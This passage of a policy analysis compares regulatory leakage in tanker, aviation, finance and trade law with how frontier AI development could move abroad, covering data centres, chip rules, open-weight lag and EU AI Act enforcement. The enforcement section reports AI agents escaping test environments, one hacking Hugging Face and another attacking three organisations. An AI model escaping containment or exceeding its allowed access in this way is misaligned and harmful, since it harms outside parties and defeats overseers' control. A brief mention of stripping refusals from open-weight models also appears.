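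Leakage could also bring lower-quality ships to the United States. The American law let large single-hull tankers continue until 2015 if they unloaded offshore. The National Research Council feared that the quality of the very large tankers serving the country would decline as Japan and South Korea introduced age limits of their own.

### How Europe brought the deadline forward

In December 1999 the single-hull tanker Erika sank off France. The European Commission proposed a faster phase-out of such ships, but governments and shipowners persuaded it to go through the IMO first. Marine Link reported in *INTERTANKO Calls For "Reasoned Solution" In Wake Of Single Hull Phase Out* that regional action remained possible if the IMO failed to agree. In April 2001 the IMO's members adopted a schedule ending in 2015, and the European Union wrote corresponding rules into its own law.

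In November 2002 the Prestige, which like the Erika was 26 years old, sank off Spain and spilled 63,000 tonnes of oil. This time the European Union acted first. *Regulation (EC) No 1726/2003* (2003) brought the main deadline forward to 2010 and banned single-hull tankers carrying heavy oil from European ports. It also required the Commission and member states to make every effort to have similar rules adopted worldwide that year.

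The IMO's Secretary-General, William O'Neil, objected that an international industry needed global standards and that the IMO had already agreed to hold a special meeting on the question, as Marine Link's *EU Single-Hull Phase-Out Elicits IMO Scorn* (2003) reported. That meeting, about six weeks after the European rules took effect, moved the international deadline to 2010 as well.

| Rule | What happened to existing single-hull tankers |
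|---|---|
| United States, 1990 | Barred by age and size from 1995, the last by 2015 |
| IMO, 1992 | Retired at 25 or 30 years, the last by 2026 |
| IMO, 2001 | Phased out from 2003 to 2015 |
| European Union, 2003 | Barred from 2003 to 2010, with some partly protected ships allowed until 2015 |
| IMO, December 2003 | Phased out by 2010, though flag states could exempt some ships for longer |

Port states kept the right to refuse the exempted ships, so a lenient flag state could not force a strict port to accept a tanker. About 800 million tonnes of oil passed through European ports each year (European Commission, 2002), and this traffic considerably strengthened the Union's threat to act alone.

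The sinking of the Prestige also showed why Europe wanted more than a rule for its own ports. A ban on entering them might well not have stopped the voyage, because the ship had loaded in Russia and Latvia, neither then in the Union, and was heading for Asia. The 2003 regulation called it "essential to persuade third countries", especially neighbours, to stop using single-hull tankers.

When American lead rules sent batteries to Mexico, the harm fell on poor families with little influence over the trade. The American tanker rule risked diverting old ships to rich countries that could close their own ports to them. Each closure left the remaining ports more exposed, giving their governments a stronger reason to follow. This could work only because the rule governs the hull, which has to enter the regulator's harbour and is easy to check there.

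### What the spill data show

Large tanker spills, those of more than 700 tonnes, have become much rarer. ITOPF, which advises shipowners and governments on spills, gives these averages:

| Period | Large spills a year |
|---|---|
| 1970s | 24.5 |
| 1980s | 9.4 |
| 1990s | 7.7 |
| 2000s | 3.2 |
| 2010s | 1.8 |
| 2020–2025 | 2.3 |

Most of the fall in spills came before any country required double hulls. The National Research Council did not attribute the low level of spills in American waters from 1991 to 1995 to the American rule, because the first mandatory phase-outs of tankers without double hulls came only in 1995. Heavier liability for spills, better inspections and stricter checks by the companies that hire tankers were more likely causes.

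The council calculated that a well-designed double hull greatly reduces the oil expected to escape after a collision or grounding. Collisions and groundings caused 294 of the 480 large spills since 1970. The drop in spills after 2000, as single-hull ships disappeared, is consistent with a benefit from double hulls. But other safety measures improved over the same years, and the spill totals don't show how much of the drop was due to each change.

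### Rating countries instead of firms

An inspector can examine a tanker's hull, but cannot tell from an aircraft at the gate whether its pilots are properly trained or whether its home regulator would ground an unsafe airline. In 1992, two years after a Colombian airliner ran out of fuel and crashed near New York, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began rating countries on whether their aviation authorities meet international standards. Some proposals would extend this approach to AI.

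A country that fails goes into Category 2. Its airlines can keep their existing flights to the United States but cannot add new ones, and US airlines cannot sell seats on those flights under their own flight codes. The restrictions apply to every airline in the country, including the safe ones, which seems unfair but gives them all a reason to press their government to improve its regulator.

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations' aviation agency, has run its own audits of national authorities since 1999. It cannot ban an airline, but other governments act on its findings. After ICAO flagged a significant safety concern about Thailand in 2015, Japan and South Korea restricted new flights by Thai airlines, and the FAA moved the country to Category 2. The European Union goes further and can ban all of a country's airlines, as it did with Indonesia's in 2007.

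The Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 countries founded in 1989 to fight money laundering, applies the same idea to finance. Its members assess one another's laws and enforcement, and it places countries with serious weaknesses on a "grey list" while they carry out an agreed plan. It asks governments to apply extra checks or countermeasures to the few countries on its "black list". The grey list imposes no sanctions, but banks often become more cautious with customers from countries on it.

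### Whether a bad rating changes conduct

Governments often respond to poor aviation safety ratings with reforms. India fell to Category 2 in January 2014, hired more inspectors and regained the top rating in April 2015. Mexico, downgraded in 2021, amended its aviation law and recovered its rating in 2023. Thailand set up a new aviation authority and reassessed its airlines. ICAO removed its warning about Thailand in 2017, but the FAA did not restore the country's top rating until 2025. These cases are good evidence that ratings change how governments regulate aviation, but weaker evidence that they make flying safer, because fatal crashes are too rare to learn much from one country's record over a few years.

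Researchers have studied the financial lists more systematically. Julia Morse's *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019) found that listed countries criminalized terrorist financing sooner than comparable unlisted countries. Kida and Paetzold's International Monetary Fund paper *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (2021) estimated that grey-listing reduced the capital flowing into a country by an average of 7.6% of GDP. If that is even roughly right, governments have a strong reason to get off the list. But listed countries often have other problems that would also drive investors away, so listing may not have caused the whole drop. Morse's finding also doesn't show that countries enforced the laws they passed.

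*Global Shell Games* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2014) reports an experiment that comes closer to testing conduct. The researchers posed as customers and emailed more than 3,700 firms that set up companies, asking for a company whose owner would be hard to trace. International standards require such firms to identify the real owner. Firms in tax havens, which had faced years of pressure from international lists, asked for proper identification more often than firms in rich countries such as the United States. The pressure may therefore have changed what firms did as well as what the law said. The result also reveals a weakness of ratings, since the countries with the most power over the list may escape the pressure it puts on others.

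### When a country may refuse goods

Governments have wide discretion to refuse foreign ships and aircraft entry to their ports and airports. Trade in goods is more tightly regulated under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which the WTO administers. Article III requires a country to treat imports no less favourably than "like" domestic products, and Article XI forbids most import bans. This creates a difficulty for process rules, which regulate how goods are produced, because two tins of tuna may be "like" products even if the fish were caught in different ways.

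In the first Tuna–Dolphin case, in 1991, Mexico challenged an American ban on tuna caught in ways that killed too many dolphins. The panel reasoned that Article III covers rules on products, and that killing dolphins during fishing does not change the tuna as a product. It therefore treated the measure as an import ban under Article XI. The United States invoked Article XX, which lists exceptions for purposes such as protecting health and conserving natural resources, but the panel held that these did not extend to animals outside American jurisdiction.

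A second panel, in 1994, dropped that geographical limit but still ruled against the United States, because the US ban could protect dolphins only by forcing other governments to change their policies. GATT members never adopted either report, so neither was binding.

The Shrimp–Turtle case changed the law's direction. The United States required its shrimp boats to fit their nets with a device that lets turtles escape, and banned shrimp from countries it had not certified as having a comparable programme. India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand complained. In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body, which heard appeals from panel rulings, accepted that turtles are an exhaustible natural resource and found that they had a sufficient connection with the United States because they migrate through American waters. It held that a ban can fall within Article XX even if it makes access to a market depend on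 another country's policies.

The United States still lost, because of how it had applied the ban. Article XX does not allow "arbitrary or unjustifiable discrimination" between countries where the same conditions prevail. American officials had insisted on essentially the same programme everywhere and refused shrimp from uncertified countries even if it was caught with the right device. They had negotiated a turtle agreement with countries in the Americas but had not negotiated seriously with the four complainants, and had given the complainants less time to adapt.

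The United States kept the ban but changed how it applied it. It agreed to certify programmes comparable in effectiveness to its own, not just identical ones, offered technical help and began talks on an agreement to protect turtles in the Indian Ocean region. Malaysia argued that the United States had to conclude an agreement before it could restrict imports. In 2001 the Appellate Body ruled that a serious, good-faith effort to negotiate one was enough, since otherwise any country could block the measure by refusing to sign.

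A government that wants to refuse goods because of how they were made must therefore tie the ban to a purpose in Article XX. The exception for conservation requires it to restrict its own producers too. The exception for human, animal or plant life or health requires it to show that the ban is necessary, which usually means that no less restrictive measure reasonably available would achieve the same purpose. It must then apply the ban even-handedly, accept other methods that are equally effective, give foreign producers a fair hearing and try to negotiate. The Appellate Body declined to rule in general on how closely the harm must be connected to the government's own territory, so that question remains unsettled. The connection should be easier to show when the harm is global.

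### Services and the missing appeals court

Services come under a separate agreement, the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS). The GATT requires equal treatment with domestic products for all goods, but under the GATS a country must give foreign suppliers market access and equal treatment only in the sectors it has listed, subject to any conditions it attached. Even in a sector it has not listed, it generally cannot favour one foreign country over another. It may recognise another country's safety licences if it gives other countries a fair chance to show that theirs are as good. The GATS does not cover rights to fly international routes, which is one reason aviation ratings have not led to WTO disputes like those over shrimp.

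The exceptions in the GATS cover public morals, public order, life and health, and compliance with certain laws, including those on safety, but not the conservation of natural resources. In a case brought by Antigua, the Appellate Body accepted in 2005 that the United States could ban online gambling to protect public morals. But it objected to discrimination, as it had with the shrimp ban, because the United States had not shown that it applied the gambling ban equally to domestic companies taking bets on horse races.

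WTO rules have become much harder to enforce. The United States blocked new appointments to the Appellate Body, which it accused of exceeding its powers, and since December 2019 the body has had too few members to hear new appeals. The WTO cannot adopt a panel's report while an appeal is pending, and without an adopted report it cannot authorise the winner to retaliate. A losing government can therefore stop a case by appealing. The European Union, China, Japan and others have agreed to use arbitration for appeals among themselves, but the United States has not joined them.

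A country that refuses unsafe goods now runs less risk of WTO-approved sanctions if the exporter's government has not accepted this arbitration. It is also more exposed if a powerful trading partner retaliates illegally. President Bush lifted his steel tariffs after losing an appeal at the WTO. When a panel ruled against a later set of American steel and aluminium tariffs in December 2022, the United States appealed the following month, but the WTO's Appellate Body had no members to hear the case.

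## Which parts of frontier AI development can move abroad

A port can turn away an unsafe tanker because the ship has to enter the harbour to deliver its oil. A frontier AI developer can serve its customers from another continent, so a government that wants to regulate how the company trains its models needs another source of leverage. It has more leverage over the parts of the business that are hard to move. Registering a company abroad is not much harder than changing a ship's flag, but moving a running data centre would be harder than moving a cement works.

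The construction time in this table comes from *AI data centers*, an overview by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry. The other times are rough estimates.

| Part | Time to move | Main obstacle | Who could stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal seat | Weeks to months | Taxes, contracts and investors | The home government, if it can block the deal |
| Staff | Months | Visas, and whether people want to go | The host country, or a home country that bars people from leaving |
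| Data centre not yet built | Up to two years to build elsewhere | Power, permits and chips | The host country, and the United States through chip licences |
| Running cluster | Rarely worth moving | The building and its power supply stay behind | The country where it stands |
| Rented foreign compute | Days or weeks, if there is spare capacity | Price and availability | The country where the chips are, and the United States |
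| Trained weights | Minutes or hours | The developer's own security | The developer and its government, but nobody after publication |

### Changing a company's nationality

A company can register in another country without moving any of its engineers. Doing so frees it from laws that bind only companies registered in the original country, but not from laws that bind every company selling there. Governments can also write rules that apply regardless of where a company is registered. American rules on AI chips cover any company whose ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, so a Chinese firm can't avoid them by buying through a Singaporean subsidiary.

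Many Chinese founders have nevertheless gone to Singapore. Bloomberg's *China's AI Startups Head to Singapore in a Bid for Global Growth* describes Tabcut, a video company that moved there from Hangzhou in March 2024. Its founders had struggled to raise money in China and could not buy the latest Nvidia chips. Some founders also left because Singapore regulates AI-generated content more lightly than China does, but it's hard to separate the effect of regulation from that of access to capital and chips.

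Manus, a start-up from Wuhan, moved its registration to Singapore in 2025 to get around American limits on investment in Chinese AI. Meta then bought it for $2 billion. But in April 2026 the Chinese government ordered the companies to undo the sale, according to Hindustan Times' *China's AI entrepreneurs are trying to leave the country*. The government also temporarily barred the founders from leaving China. Manus said it would operate independently again and promised to make products for the Chinese market.

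Beijing then required AI companies to get permission before raising Western money, and banned the export of AI technology, including frontier models and source code. Some companies with holding companies in places such as the Cayman Islands moved their registration back to the mainland, presumably to win approval for a Chinese stock-market listing.

A large state can therefore pull a company back even after the company has changed its nationality. But Beijing's hold on Manus came partly from its power over the founders, and it has little power over founders who stay abroad. The controls that brought Manus back may have persuaded others to stay away. Hindustan Times reports that founders are still leaving, but more discreetly. Some now start their companies in Singapore, with partners who are not Chinese citizens. Several recent arrivals said they would not return because of reports that China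 had extended its travel restrictions to the relatives of AI researchers and executives.

The Singapore cases are weaker evidence about frontier developers. Manus made an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks for its user, and relied largely on other companies' models, so it had no giant data centre to leave behind. A small firm can also split its work between countries. One Singapore-registered company that makes software for reading text in images uses contractors in Chengdu for most of its engineering.

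### Where the staff go

American developers have been adding staff abroad. Anthropic plans London offices for 800 employees, and OpenAI said it would double its London staff from 200, according to Shehadi's *UK seeks AI sovereignty while US tech companies expand in London*. Although these were expansions rather than relocations, a company with a large foreign office could shift work there faster than one that first had to find a building and obtain visas.

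In April 2026 OpenAI also shelved a plan for a British data centre because of high energy costs and uncertainty over copyright law. Britain was attracting the company's researchers while losing its compute, so a rule that deters one may have little effect on the other.

### Existing clusters and the next ones

The largest AI data centre by power is the one Amazon built for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates that in November its computers could draw about 1,037 megawatts, more than the average demand of the city of San Diego. Colossus 2 in Tennessee could draw 946 megawatts, and OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, could draw 824. Epoch AI bases its estimates on evidence such as satellite images and permits, and about 80% of them should fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure.

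The five largest AI data centres by planned size are all in the United States. Microsoft's site in Wisconsin should reach 2,263 megawatts in 2028. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has only about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI tracks 86 sites, which hold an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute. Most are American, even though it includes smaller sites if they are in other countries.

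The software firm Cargoson estimates that 45% of the world's data centres are in the United States. That figure is a poor measure of frontier AI capacity, because it counts a small server hall and a gigawatt campus equally.

A developer would have little reason to dismantle a running cluster to escape a rule. It could ship the chips, but it would lose months of computing and need another building with the same power supply. The cost of the new plant (k) in the condition for moving a plant, c > d + t + k, therefore helps the country that already has the cluster keep it.

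A country could keep every data centre it has today and still lose its place at the frontier within a few years. Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that pace, the largest site two years from now will have about 11 times the capacity of today's largest. Developers who want to stay at the frontier have to keep building, and they have to pay for each new data centre whether they build it at home or abroad.

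The transport cost (t) is also close to zero, since a finished model can be sent over a cable. Most of the remaining cost is d, the other costs of working abroad. A company needs a reliable supply of power, permission to build, and chips that may require an American licence. For the United States, these requirements probably matter more than the money already spent on existing sites.

### American limits on data centres in 2026

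In 2026 several American states and hundreds of local governments restricted new data centres. These restrictions offer a rough test of whether builders go abroad when they meet resistance at home. Their supporters worried mainly about electricity bills, water and land, and none of the restrictions was an AI safety rule.

In July Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed a one-year moratorium on new hyperscale (very large) data centres. In Texas, the largest market, the grid operator, ERCOT, stopped approving new connections for large data centres on 3 August while it audited them. On 21 September Governor Greg Abbott told the state's environmental regulator to stop issuing them permits. The regulator resumed issuing permits in mid-November, after Abbott lost his bid for re-election, but National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* found no sign by 28 November that the grid pause had ended. Abbott's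 successor, Gina Hinojosa, has promised a new pause on permits after she takes office on 19 January.

Voters backed limits in 53 of the 54 local ballot measures decided by 20 November, according to a Ballotpedia count reported in IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Wants To Ban Us Firms From Building Overseas Data Centres* (2026).

Estimates of the effect vary widely. In August, BloombergNEF analysts warned that the Texas pause put 20% of planned American capacity at risk of delay (Walton 2026, *Texas data center pause puts 20% of US pipeline at risk*). Thomas (2026) gave a higher figure in *Newly Elected Governors Could Pause 41% of America's Planned Data Centers*, though he thought early talk of the end of the boom was wrong. Goldman Sachs estimated that moratoriums could delay up to 45% of planned data centres.

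The research firm SemiAnalysis found a much smaller effect when it checked whether more than 300 local moratoriums would change the opening dates of individual projects. Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* reports that the firm expected delays to about 2.3 gigawatts, including 0.8 from New York's pause, compared with 38 gigawatts due to open in 2027. Most moratoriums stop only new applications, so they don't affect projects that already have approval. Michigan had 45 moratoriums, but they would delay almost no planned capacity. The 2.3-gigawatt total excludes the Texas permit pause.

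Rystad Energy's *Democrats Are About To Run 77% Of America's Data Center Pipeline* (2026), which covers Texas, calculates that a new pause lasting until September 2027 would delay about 3 of the 121 gigawatts of data center capacity it expects the country to add from 2027 to 2030. Another year of pauses would raise the delayed capacity to more than 10 gigawatts, most of which would still open by the end of 2030. Slow construction delays far more capacity than the pauses would, pushing nearly a third of what the firm expects for 2027 and 2028 past its planned year.

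The low estimates are more useful, because developers announce far more than they build. In August, ERCOT's queue held more than 1,800 requests totaling about 474 gigawatts, but demand on the Texas grid has never gone much above 90 gigawatts, so a percentage of such a queue mostly measures speculation.

Some developers in Texas started work before receiving permits, including SpaceX, which began installing gas turbines at its site near Brownsville, according to Cleanview's *Texas Just Started Approving Data Center Permits Again*. The state approved 2.9 gigawatts of gas plants for data centres within days of lifting its permit pause, but developers have yet to build most of the plants that have permits.

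Higher costs may last longer than the pauses. For contracts signed from January 2027, Virginia will require data centres to commit to the grid for 14 years and put up collateral of as much as $1.5 million per megawatt, or up to $1.5 billion for a 1,000-megawatt site.

A builder blocked in one state can also go to another. Archie Hall of *The Economist* guessed that the local restrictions would affect where companies build data centres more than whether they build them. A national safety rule would apply in every state, so it could push more projects abroad than the local restrictions did.

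### Projects announced abroad

Google's parent company, Alphabet, announced $15 billion of data centres in Malaysia the day after the elections of 3 November, though it had almost certainly planned them before the vote. Google had announced its Finnish data centres, also worth $15 billion, in September, after the first state restrictions. Anthropic has plans in Canada and Australia, and said in its filing for a stock-market listing that it was looking for sites around the world to reduce "concentration risks".

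Companies have other reasons to build abroad. Some governments require their citizens' data to stay in the country, and customers get faster responses from a nearby server. Some foreign projects also began well before the American restrictions. Google announced an $850 million data centre in Uruguay in 2024, according to a New Republic article on Latin America. The article calls a wholesale move to the region unrealistic.

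An announcement is evidence of relocation only if the company would otherwise have built the same capacity at home. None of these examples shows that. Better evidence would be a company cancelling an American site because of a restriction and ordering the same capacity elsewhere.

In *Data center diaspora*, Sunnucks quotes the head of a Hungarian recycling company who expects "diversification, not an exodus". That may well be right, but many people quoted in such articles sell services to data-centre builders or promote a particular region. Their forecasts, like surveys by vendors, are poor evidence of how much capacity has moved.

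Data centres meet local resistance abroad too. Google halted work on two data centres in Finland after a local outcry, according to The Week's *Data centers*. The Finnish regulator found that the company had started clearing land without the required environmental assessments. ACS's *Australian data centre builds face Trump tax threat* reports that a proposed data centre in Queensland, with Anthropic as its main tenant, drew 595 public submissions that opposed it or asked for a delay.

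On 20 November President Trump said his administration would not allow American companies to build data centres in other countries. He then added, "If they do that, they can", but promised "a tremendous tax" on those that did. *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas* (Mollman, 2026) reports that he singled out the Finnish project and admitted he had not yet told his own officials about the idea.

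The statement has no legal force. Trump gave no tax rate or date and named no law that would let him act. Only Congress can impose a new tax, and from January the Democrats will control both houses. But a company planning a foreign site now has to consider that the US government might penalise it. The government also decides on licences for the chips the site would need.

### Using compute without moving

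A developer can keep its staff and registration at home and train a model on rented chips abroad. Training is especially suited to this because no user is waiting for an answer, so distance from users hardly matters. Many safety rules would apply to training, and renting abroad would avoid those that cover only data centres inside the country. The developer would also have to move its legal seat or its staff to avoid rules that cover its conduct wherever the computers are.

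Chinese companies have rented computing capacity in foreign data centres to get around American limits on chip exports. For years the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) advised that renting out capacity was not an export, because the customer received no chip or software. In November 2026 it changed its position and issued a rule on remote access. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions.

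The rule requires a licence when a data centre anywhere in the world uses the covered chips to give companies from China and certain other countries more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that the limit equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. This is far below what a frontier developer needs, since the first Colossus data centre had the computing power of 100,000 H100s in September 2024. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the rule can also apply to chips already installed abroad if the operator starts renting them to a restricted company.

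The US restriction on remote access to advanced AI chips may not survive a challenge in court. The Bureau of Industry and Security had earlier supported a bill that would give it power over remote access, which suggests it doubted whether it already had that power, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The House passed the bill in January, but the Senate has not.

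This rule concerns national security, not AI safety, and its reach depends on American control of the chips. A country that supplies no essential part of a data centre could not copy it.

Weights are easier to move than anything else a developer has. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, fills one terabyte, which a 10-gigabit-per-second connection can send in about 13 minutes. A government can forbid the transfer, as China has done for frontier models, but it has to rely on the company to obey and to keep out thieves. Once a developer publishes its weights, people in other countries will have copies that no government can recall.

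### Threats to leave

AI companies have warned several times that strict laws would drive them away. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company might stop operating in Europe if it could not comply with the European Union's AI Act, then a draft. Within days he said OpenAI had no plans to leave, and that September the company announced its first EU office, in Dublin.

In August 2024 Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, wrote that California's SB 1047, a safety bill for very large AI models, could lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state. Scott Wiener, the senator behind the bill, replied that it would cover any company doing business in California, wherever it had its headquarters. To avoid the bill, a developer would therefore have had to give up its Californian customers as well as its offices there. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September.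 A year later he signed a narrower law on frontier models, and OpenAI and Anthropic kept their headquarters in San Francisco.

A company has reason to make such a threat whether or not it plans to leave, since lawmakers may soften the bill in response. The asbestos industry similarly warned in the 1970s that foreign competition would ruin it. AI companies stayed, but this does not prove they were bluffing, because SB 1047 never took effect and European governments changed the AI Act before adopting it. A company may also quietly drop an investment without leaving the country, as OpenAI did with its data centre in Britain.

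### Being overtaken by developers elsewhere

A safety rule can fail even if no company moves. Suppose every regulated developer stays and complies, but a foreign developer that was going to build a dangerous model anyway builds it a few months later. The leakage rate is zero, because the rule did not cause the foreign project, but people are no safer once that model exists.

Open-weight models give some idea of how far behind the followers are. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. The gap was 8 points on its capabilities index, about the same as between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists later estimates of longer lags in some fields, with six to seven months for cyber capabilities and about seven months for a test of visual reasoning.

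Such a lag usually looks backwards. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, defines it for each open model as

lag = D − T

where D is the model's release date and T is the date when a closed model first reached the same score. In June 2026 GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 51 on an index compiled by another firm, Artificial Analysis. GPT-5.4 had reached that level 3.4 months earlier. But the best closed model by then, Claude Fable 5, scored 60, and the lag of 3.4 months does not reveal how long an open model would take to get there.

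The four-month figure also does not measure how far China is behind the United States. Many of the leading open-weight models are Chinese, but Google and OpenAI have released open-weight models too, and Alibaba keeps some of its models closed. The figure excludes models that companies use internally and have not released, and it does not measure how safe any model is.

Even so, a lag of a few months is surprisingly short given the American lead in data centres. This may be partly because followers can rent compute abroad, study published methods, and train on the answers of leading models, a technique called distillation. If so, having most of the compute protects a country's lead less than the size of its clusters suggests.

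Suppose a rule makes regulated developers progress more slowly by a fraction s, while their rivals continue at the old pace. If the regulated developers start L months ahead, then

months until rivals catch up = L ÷ s

A rule that slows the leader's progress by 25% lets rivals catch up after 16 months if the lead is four months, and after 28 months if it is seven. A rule that adds three months of testing before each release, without slowing work on the next model, would cut a four-month lead to one month and leave it there. If rivals depend on copying, this calculation probably overstates how quickly they would catch up, because a slower leader would give them less to copy.

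### When one careless developer is enough

How much these months matter depends on the kind of harm. If the harm depends on how many people use unsafe systems, a rule that covers the most popular systems prevents most of it, even if a few developers elsewhere ignore safety. But a single capable model without safeguards may be enough to cause a weakest-link harm, such as helping someone make a pathogen that spreads worldwide. If that model came from a developer that had never been based in the regulating country, moving every regulated company's headquarters back there would not help.

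Open weights make the problem worse because anyone with enough compute can run the model and train away its refusals, so the least careful actor may not be a developer. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, also from Z.ai, had turned security fixes for six releases of the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes, for roughly $1,000 per release.

A rule that binds only the leading developers mostly delays harms of this kind. A delay of six or seven months may be useful in cybersecurity, since software makers can use the regulated models to find and repair flaws before open-weight models can exploit them. The same delay helps much less against a pathogen if a vaccine takes longer than that to develop and distribute.

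## Selling into regulated markets: European and American state AI laws

A government that cannot stop a company from training a model abroad may still be able to keep the model out of its own market. The European Union uses this power in its AI Act, which became law in 2024. *Article 2* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) applies the Act to any company that places a general-purpose AI model on the Union's market, wherever the company is based. This means making the model available there for the first time, which an American company can do without a European office by opening its service to European customers.

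### What the AI Act requires

Every company that sells such a model in the Union must document it, tell businesses that build on it what it can and cannot do, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers have heavier duties for models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. According to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), they must test these models, including by deliberately trying to make them misbehave. They must also reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents, and protect the models and their hardware from attack. An open licence does not exempt them. The European Commission wants them to address dangers including chemical and biological incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI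 Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

Most of these duties concern what happens inside the company, so they resemble process rules. The EU makes them a condition of sale, much as the United States made turtle protection a condition of importing shrimp. Checking compliance is easier in one respect than it was for circuit boards cleaned with CFCs, because officials can test a model's abilities themselves. But they still depend on the company's records to learn how well it guarded the model during training.

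### The first months of enforcement

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties through its AI Office since 2 August 2026. The office can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, require the developer to correct problems and, in serious cases, restrict the model's availability in the Union. According to Mondaq, the maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual sales. At 3%, a company with annual sales of €50 billion could owe €1.5 billion. A restriction would affect less of the developer's business than a fine based on worldwide sales, because the developer could still sell the model outside the Union.

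In late August the AI Office sent its first requests for information. Mondaq dates them to 29 August, but Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, gives 24 August. One set covered security, testing by outside experts and monitoring after release, and the other covered copyright and training data. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the first set went to about 10 companies with the most advanced models and the second to about 20, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. The recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and Chinese firms.

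The requests came after AI agents broke out of test environments over the summer. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and Anthropic said its Claude model had attacked three organisations during testing. On 6 November the AI Office asked both companies how many such incidents had occurred and which were in Europe. Virkkunen said the companies do report incidents, but that the Commission had learned of some from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

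Some outlets, including Punto Informatico in *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, reported prematurely in October that the Commission had opened an investigation. In early December a Commission spokesperson said that the Commission had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month, or possibly in January.

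The Commission has few people for this work. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff in July (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), and the whole AI Office employs about 125. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, says this is nowhere near enough. The New Indian Express reported that an EU official, speaking anonymously, admitted the Union may hesitate to use its full powers against American firms because Europe depends on their technology. The Union's large market gives it leverage only if developers believe the Union would shut them out. Banning a leading model would hurt European businesses that rely on it, so the threat has the same weakness as a trade ban that harms the countries imposing it.

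### What triggers the American state laws

California's frontier-model law, SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in 2025, covers models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, 2026). This is ten times the European threshold. Developers of these models must report critical safety incidents to the state. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties and must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. Neither threshold depends on where the company trained the model or has its headquarters, though California would need some connection to the company, such as offices or customers in the state, to enforce the law.

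New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, applies to frontier models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in the state. A developer with no staff in New York can therefore be covered if it serves customers there. An Illinois law in force since January 2026 forbids employers to use AI in ways that discriminate in decisions such as hiring. It applies when AI is used in an Illinois workplace, and the employer is responsible for complying, not the company that built the model.

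The federal government has tried to override state AI laws. A 2025 budget bill included a proposed moratorium on them, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove it. That December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge the laws in court. An executive order cannot override a state law, so doing that would take a court ruling or an act of Congress. But the threat of being overridden may still weaken these laws' influence, as it may with California's car standards.

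### Which safeguards spread to other markets

Whether people outside the regulated market benefit depends largely on the safeguard. As with cars, a firm gives everyone the safer design when that costs less than making and maintaining a second version without the safeguard, or c × q < F. For an AI model, q is the number of customers in unregulated markets, c is the developer's cost of giving each one the safeguard, including any lost business, and F is the cost of the second version.

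Suppose a rule requires developers to prevent their models from helping anyone make a pathogen, and one developer complies by removing detailed virology from the training data. Some of its 300 million customers in unregulated markets find the safer model less useful, which costs the developer an average of $0.20 per customer over the model's life, or $60 million in total. A second version with the virology included would need another training run from the beginning, at a cost of perhaps $500 million, so the developer sells the safer model everywhere.

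Now suppose the developer leaves the training data alone and adds a filter that blocks answers about virology. Running the filter everywhere would again cost $60 million in lost business. But limiting it to European users would cost perhaps $1 million, so the developer does that. It would run the filter worldwide only if doing so cost less than about a third of a cent per customer.

Developers could also keep two versions of some training safeguards fairly cheaply. They usually teach a model to refuse dangerous requests after the longest and most expensive stage of training, so they could make a second version of the model without repeating that stage.

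| Safeguard | Cost of giving it to everyone | Cost of a second version | Who gets it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing data before training | $60 million | $500 million | Everyone |
| Teaching refusals late in training | $60 million | $20 million | Regulated markets |
| Filter switched by country | $60 million | $1 million | Regulated markets |

In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, Siegmann and Anderljung use "early forking" for changes that a developer must make early in development. They treat this as one reason two versions of a product can be expensive, since the company has to maintain both from then on.

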